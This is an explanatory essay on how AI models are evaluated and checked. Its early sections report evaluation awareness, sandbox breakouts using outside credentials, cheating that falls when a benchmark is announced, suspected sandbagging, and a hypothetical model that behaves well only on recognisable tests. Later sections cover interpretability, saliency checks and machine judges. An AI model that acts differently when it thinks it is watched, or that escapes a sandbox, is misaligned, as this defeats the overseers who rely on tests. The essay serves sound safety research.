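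For its November system card, Anthropic also used a measure that does not depend on what the model writes. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more.

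These scores can be compared with how often models broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code:

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for awareness | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Greater awareness could explain some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% between the two Mythos models, but something else must also matter, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and broke out about a sixth as often. The comparison is rough, because the two columns come from different tests.

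Cheema mainly objects that the card gives little information about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This criticism is fair because the 43% could include transcripts in which the model avoided a harmful act because it seemed to be in a test, and others in which awareness changed something trivial. Anthropic responds to the wider problem by saying that it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research.

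In an outside experiment, Peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. However, it tests the response directly and needs no access to the model's internal values.

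OpenAI's November system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He also suspects that the model underperformed on some biology tests because it detected that it was being tested, a behaviour called *sandbagging*. A lack of ability would also produce low scores, and another evaluator found large improvements in biology.

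In September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the findings on test awareness. Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, which would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

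### When models behave worse in tests

Models do not always look safer when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether agents respect warnings that they meet during a long task. All six OpenAI models in the study did worse in the safety test than in comparable real situations.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, but they also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

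The model's guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Some models instead guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for such an instruction has a reason to ignore it, and these runs succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

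These figures show only a correlation, and a clearer scenario could make both the right guess and the right action more likely. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed the instructions. Telling the model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct or incorrect objective shifted success substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the line added to that prompt also hinted at what the benchmark measured. However, the tests were only approximately matched with real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

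Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, reports that models mistook production use for a test about as often as they recognised simulated deployment as one, which was not true of traditional evaluations. Simulated deployment also predicted misbehaviour rates better in categories where those rates had changed by at least half.

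OpenAI also sees limits to this approach, and set out its position on 3 December in *How we measure alignment* (2026). The company combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, it warns that even a simulation built from real conversations can contain inconsistent replies from simulated tools, which a capable model may notice. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce researchers will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour.

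### What a pass implies about untested situations

A *black-box* test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. If a model passes 3,000 cases without a failure, a standard calculation puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the situations that matter. If the model can recognise every case as a test, the calculation bounds the failure rate only for tests that the model can recognise.

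Suppose a model uses a well-behaved component to answer inputs that look like tests and a different component to answer all others. Recognisable tests can never reveal the second component, however many the model passes. This also applies to tests of dangerous abilities, since the well-behaved component might answer as if the model lacked them.

The argument works even if current models have no such switch, because any inference from tested to untested situations depends on an assumption about how the model works, and test results alone can't establish that assumption. People with different assumptions can therefore read the same perfect score as reassuring or as worthless. A developer might reasonably assume that a model treats two nearly identical requests alike, but it is harder to assume that the model treats tests and real use alike when the developer's own system card reports that it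 distinguishes them.

Records of real use fill part of the gap, because they include situations that the model does not take for tests. They help less with rare, high-stakes situations, which may not have occurred yet, and they come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Evidence from inside the model could support the assumption that a refusal in a test predicts a refusal in real use. In the blackmail test, researchers could weaken the model's representation of harm to the victim and, separately, its representation of the scenario as fake. If only the first change altered the model's decision, they would have a reason to expect a refusal in a real office too. They could then check whether the same representation of harm is active when the model processes anonymised records of real use, where the situations are less dramatic.

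This evidence also comes from particular inputs, so relying on it means assuming that the model uses the same computation in situations nobody has examined. That assumption is narrower than assuming good behaviour everywhere, and researchers can check it on new cases. But current tools leave much of a large model's computation unexplained, and an undetected part of it could still change the decision.

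## Can people judge whether a response is plausible?

A metamorphic test works only if someone knows how the output should change. In the best-known case of people catching an implausible response, researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One model consisted of rules that a person could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than others.

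The rule made no medical sense, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that care. Held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same treatment.

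The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUROC (here, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers were certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

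### Editing the asthma curve

Twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to another of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. Their model gives each feature its own curve, adds a few heat maps for pairs of features, and sums the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, cancer) + …

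probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

This model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a less readable method. It also rated asthma patients as lower risk. Because the score is a sum of terms, a person can change the asthma term without changing the others. The researchers suggest either removing the term or having experts redraw it. The table uses made-up numbers for a patient whose other terms add up to −2.2.

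| Version of the model | Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.5 | −2.7 | 6% |
| Term removed | 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Term redrawn | +0.5 | −1.7 | 15% |

To redraw the asthma term, an editor needs to know the risk for asthma patients who don't get intensive care, and the data include too few such patients to estimate it. Removing the term may not be enough either, because other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, could carry some of the same information. The editor has to check those curves too.

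Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem when they examined their model, because someone had found it by reading a rule in the 1990s. But the newer model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause. The earlier project had missed these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American scientific society AAAS, explains that the rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so people reading its rules could see the asthma problem but had no way to see the others.

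### Telling real output from simulated

In 1980 the simulation researcher Lee Schruben proposed a more formal way to use experts, modelled on Turing's test. The tester prints reports from the real system and the simulation in the same format, shuffles them, and asks people who work with the system to sort the real from the simulated. If they succeed, the tester asks how they recognised the simulated reports, and the modeller can work on those differences. With five reports of each kind, someone guessing has a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly.

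If the experts fail to sort the reports, this is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the reports may omit whatever would reveal the difference, or the experts may not know the system well enough. The test also provides little evidence about how the model responds to changes. The warehouse model that shipped goods it did not have would have passed, because its reports for ordinary weeks matched the company's records.

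Some systems are easier to imitate convincingly than others. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, a Stanford paper from the early 1970s, tested whether experts could tell interviews with paranoid patients from interviews with a program that simulated paranoia. A paranoid patient may refuse a question or change the subject, and a program can do the same without having processed the question properly. Crowds are harder to imitate. *A Turing Test for Crowds* (Webster and Amos, 2019) found that 384 untrained student volunteers could reliably tell real crowds from simulated ones.

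### Noticing an overpriced flat

People who use a model in their work usually see its output for one case at a time. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps such people notice its mistakes. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York flats using a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions nearly always made the same predictions.

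The important cases were flats with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced them because it added the full amount for every extra bathroom. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates were from the model's prediction, and the table gives the results for the flat with three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Did people who saw the coefficients correct the model less? |
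|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it, but they were worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and the effect of the warning supports this.

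Readable models may still help people find faults, despite these results. The researchers designed the unusual flats by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The participants were only asked to price individual flats, which is a different task from searching the whole model for bad responses. They were also members of the public, so property valuers might have done better.

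### Predicting a model from its explanations

Researchers have developed methods for explaining individual outputs of models that nobody can read directly. A natural test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Before and after seeing explanations, the students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Half of the networks' outputs were wrong, so students could not do well just by classifying the inputs correctly themselves.

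In one example, the network had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The students then had to predict its rating after "sucks" was changed to "bothers". One method, LIME, approximates a model near a given input with a weighted sum. It showed that "funny" and "moment" had driven the first rating. Both words were still in the altered version, which suggested that the rating would stay positive, and it did.

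Such successes were rare. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses to test five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10. No other gain was clearly different from zero. They tested 20 combinations, some of them overlapping, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if no method helped. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed useful effects.

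Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing an explanation they had rated highly.

Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar gap with GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 volunteers to predict the model's answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to a variant, such as whether *some* birds fly. When they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

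A gain of 14 in 700 could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, and some of the volunteers' comments suggest a reason for it. An explanation could be persuasive about the first question but omit the information needed to answer the second, and this led a few volunteers to abandon a correct guess.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and people may find the leading models of 2026 easier or harder to predict. If a model is nearly always right, someone who knows the subject can predict its answers by answering the questions themselves. They could do this without understanding the model, and their predictions would fail in the rare cases where the model is wrong.

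Models that write out long reasoning give people more to read, but readers may misunderstand how the steps depend on each other. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests this directly. Participants see a chain of reasoning with one step marked, and pick which of four earlier steps, if deleted, would change the marked one. Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers can determine the correct answer by deleting each step and letting the model continue, so the test compares human judgement with the model's behaviour.

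### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect what the model computed. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 was plausible but not faithful. The asthma curve showed exactly what the model computed, but doctors would not have believed it.

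"Plausible" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A *response* is plausible if it agrees with what people know about rivers or patients, which can be a lot, while an *explanation* is plausible if it agrees with what people imagine the model is doing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They suggest this could be worse than having no faithful account at all, since the judge would rely on the explanation.

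Even an explanation that helps people do their jobs can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would never show which words the model had used.

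Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies less well to the prediction tests above. Someone who can reliably predict how a model will respond to altered inputs knows something true about its response, however they learned it, but they cannot infer the mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg also think complete faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of rejecting every method that fails once.

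### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test explanations without asking anyone whether they look right. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. If the map describes what the network has learned, it should change when the researchers destroy what the network has learned. They did this in two ways:

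- They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output and working back one layer at a time.
- They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise them and could do no better than guessing on new images.

Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a trained network. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, although a network with random weights would have produced almost the same outline. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the tests.

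A small calculation shows how a map can look sensible regardless of the network. Some methods multiply each pixel's brightness by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to that pixel. Take four pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, where the background is 0:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
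| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Gradient, random network | −2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −9 | 24 |

Both maps highlight only the pixels of the digit, because the background is zero whatever the gradient. The sign of pixel 3 has changed, but a viewer who looks only at which pixels stand out would miss this. Adebayo and colleagues observed the same thing in real maps. With random weights, the shapes still looked right, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero.

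*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that these checks have a weakness, because their results depend on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method that fails the original check may therefore be adequate for some tasks, but its maps of single-object pictures are still not evidence that the network works properly.

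### How much there is to check

Even if people could judge any single response perfectly, they would run out of time to judge them all. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs that might interact, such as age and cancer in the pneumonia model. The table assumes that each pair takes one minute to inspect.

| Inputs | Pairs | Time to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 46 (the pneumonia data) | 1,035 | 17 hours |
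| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,325 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the work in the last row would take one person about four years. A thousand inputs form more than 166 million groups of three, which would take over a thousand years.

Caruana and colleagues avoided this by limiting their model to 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can look through all 56 curves and heat maps in an hour. They also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It had 4,456 terms, and checking them all at a minute each would take 74 hours. Their paper instead shows the six most important terms for each of three patients. That is enough to explain those three predictions, but a fault like the asthma one could be in any of the terms not shown.

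A language model's inputs are not a fixed list of variables. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000, there are about 100 million ways to change a single token, and most of them produce nonsense. The changes people care about, such as a politer tone or a different order of facts, involve many tokens at once, and a tester has to think of them. Tracing the mechanism takes even longer, one to two hours per prompt.

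### Checking a sample, or only what matters

The simplest remedy is to inspect a random sample. Checking 3,000 of the 499,500 pairs would take 50 hours. As with the 3,000 safety tests in the previous section, finding no faults would put the share of faulty pairs below about 1 in 1,000, but that could still be about 500 pairs. If only ten pairs are faulty, the sample has a 6% chance of including any of them. The 1-in-1,000 limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, the limit rises to 1 in 500.

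A reviewer can do better by first inspecting the terms that have a large effect on many predictions. Caruana and colleagues report that a few terms often account for most of a model's behaviour. The model's intended use narrows the list further. Caruana (2022) points out in his slides that the unedited pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment. A reviewer at a bank would look first at how a mortgage model responds to house prices.

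A short list contains only the faults someone has already thought of. In the pneumonia project, a list written after researchers discovered the asthma rule might have included only asthma. A better list starts from the cause of the fault. If extra treatment made asthma look protective, it could do the same for any condition that worries doctors, so a reviewer can ask doctors which conditions they treat most urgently and check whether the model links each one to higher or lower risk. This would have caught chest pain and heart disease. It would also cover pregnancy, which the 1990s researchers worried about but could not check in a neural network.

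### Stating expectations before seeing the result

People are good at explaining a curve once they have seen it. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently. Both explanations are reasonable, but people could have explained a jump at 62 or 75 just as easily. If reviewers can explain any curve, their approval doesn't help distinguish plausible curves from implausible ones.

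Writing down the expected sign and rough size beforehand prevents this. The third flat-pricing experiment gives the idea some support, because people who had priced every flat themselves no longer did worse when they saw the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend the practice but had not tested it on its own, since the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, including what people saw on the screen as they made their final estimate.

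A tester could also borrow from Schruben and the sanity checks by mixing the model's curves with false ones. For each of ten features, the expert sees the model's curve and its mirror image, and picks the one they think matches the real system. An expert who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the model's curve every time. If experts choose the mirror image about half the time, either the model is wrong or they have no clear expectation, and their approval of that model's other curves should count for little.

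All of this takes experts' time, and nobody can write down half a million expectations. For large models, developers increasingly use another model to judge the responses.

### Machine-written labels

Researchers who study the inside of a language model often use a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder and breaks the model's internal values into features. There can be tens of thousands of features or more, so a second language model labels each one, for example as "words about rivers", based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are good, the label gets a high score without anyone having to look at it.

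Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation check to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and automatically labelled and scored features from both versions. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model a different random code for each word every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

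The labels for the random models may have been accurate. A random network still treats the same word similarly each time, so some of its features respond to one particular word, and a label that names the word is correct. But such a feature doesn't show what the model has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the score did not measure this range, so trivial features can still get a high average score.

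A label can also pass its test while misdescribing the feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue this about natural language autoencoders, the description method Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. A description can be enough to reconstruct a model's internal values without being true of them, just as a cloakroom ticket can identify a coat without describing it.

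In one case, a description of a model's internal values partway through a couplet included a plan to end on "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into internal values, and added the difference to the model's values. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the values affect its output. Šekrst and Geld accept such evidence but think it often doesn't fully support the description. For example, the values may be described as a belief that the model is being tested when they only record that the prompt looks artificial. In either case, the model would respond in the same way to a more realistic prompt.

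### Machine judges

A language model can also replace the people in a prediction test, reading the explanations and then predicting what the model under study will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between such scores and people's judgements of how useful the explanations were. This correlation is not strong support, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings did not predict their own accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour.

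Hong and Roth compared machine judges with people more directly. Explanations from GPT-4 and other models raised the weaker machine judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, while GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by 2. On the questions the volunteers answered, the machine's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A developer who relied on the machines would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

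Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a reason to distrust language models as judges even when they succeed. They asked the models to predict the output of small text classifiers, such as one that reads a biography and names the person's profession. They chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means a judge that always gave the correct profession would score 50%. On several datasets, a judge given no explanations and no examples of the classifier's output scored above 70%. Even if it matched all of the classifier's correct answers, it must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

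Adding explanations changed the judges' predictions only slightly. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another produced "scholarship" and "professor", yet the average score was 71% with both. The judges seemed to be answering the original question themselves, and a person with a strong opinion might take the same shortcut.

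Hiding the names of the categories, so that the judge has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", does not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only stated which class meant "surgeon", and these scored higher than every real method despite explaining nothing about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend including such a baseline in every test, using more of the cases where the classifier is wrong, and comparing several judges.

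Machine judges could still help filter out explanations that are only well written. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting the evidence behind an answer in more fluent language barely improved a machine judge's predictions, while quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template helped substantially.

Neither Hong and Roth nor Poché and colleagues compared the machines with specialists such as doctors or hydrologists. A developer who wants to replace such experts with a machine judge should first have both judge the same few hundred responses. Overall agreement would be misleading, because if 1% of the responses are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time. The developer needs to know how many of the bad responses the judge catches, and may have to add bad responses, such as mirrored curves, if the sample has too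 few to measure this.

### When experts do not know, or the model knows more

Experts can be confident about some parts of a curve and have no idea about others. The pneumonia model's predicted risk falls above the age of 100. Very few patients are that old, and Caruana and colleagues doubt that the fall is real, so in his later slides Caruana forces the curve not to fall. But nobody had a firm expectation about the jump at 86, just as hydrologists have none about how warming will change a river's lowest flows.

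Overruling the model whenever it looks odd would also discard real knowledge, because some of the odd-looking detail helps it predict. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. Smooth curves, which many people would find more natural than jagged ones, also made the model less accurate.

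The researchers suggest training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump at 86 was an accident of the first sample. This would not reveal the cause of a jump that persisted. The asthma pattern would have persisted in any sample from hospitals that sent asthma patients to intensive care. Separating the effect of a condition from the effect of its treatment requires either data in which the treatment varied for reasons other than the condition, or an experiment, which doctors cannot ethically run here because it would mean withholding intensive care.

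When neither is available, the consequences of each possible mistake can guide the decision. A hospital that wrongly treats a patient as high risk pays for an unnecessary stay and exposes the patient to infections on the ward, but if it wrongly treats the patient as low risk, the patient may die at home. A doctor who cannot explain why a model rates some group as unusually low risk therefore has good reason to ignore that rating, even though the model may be right.
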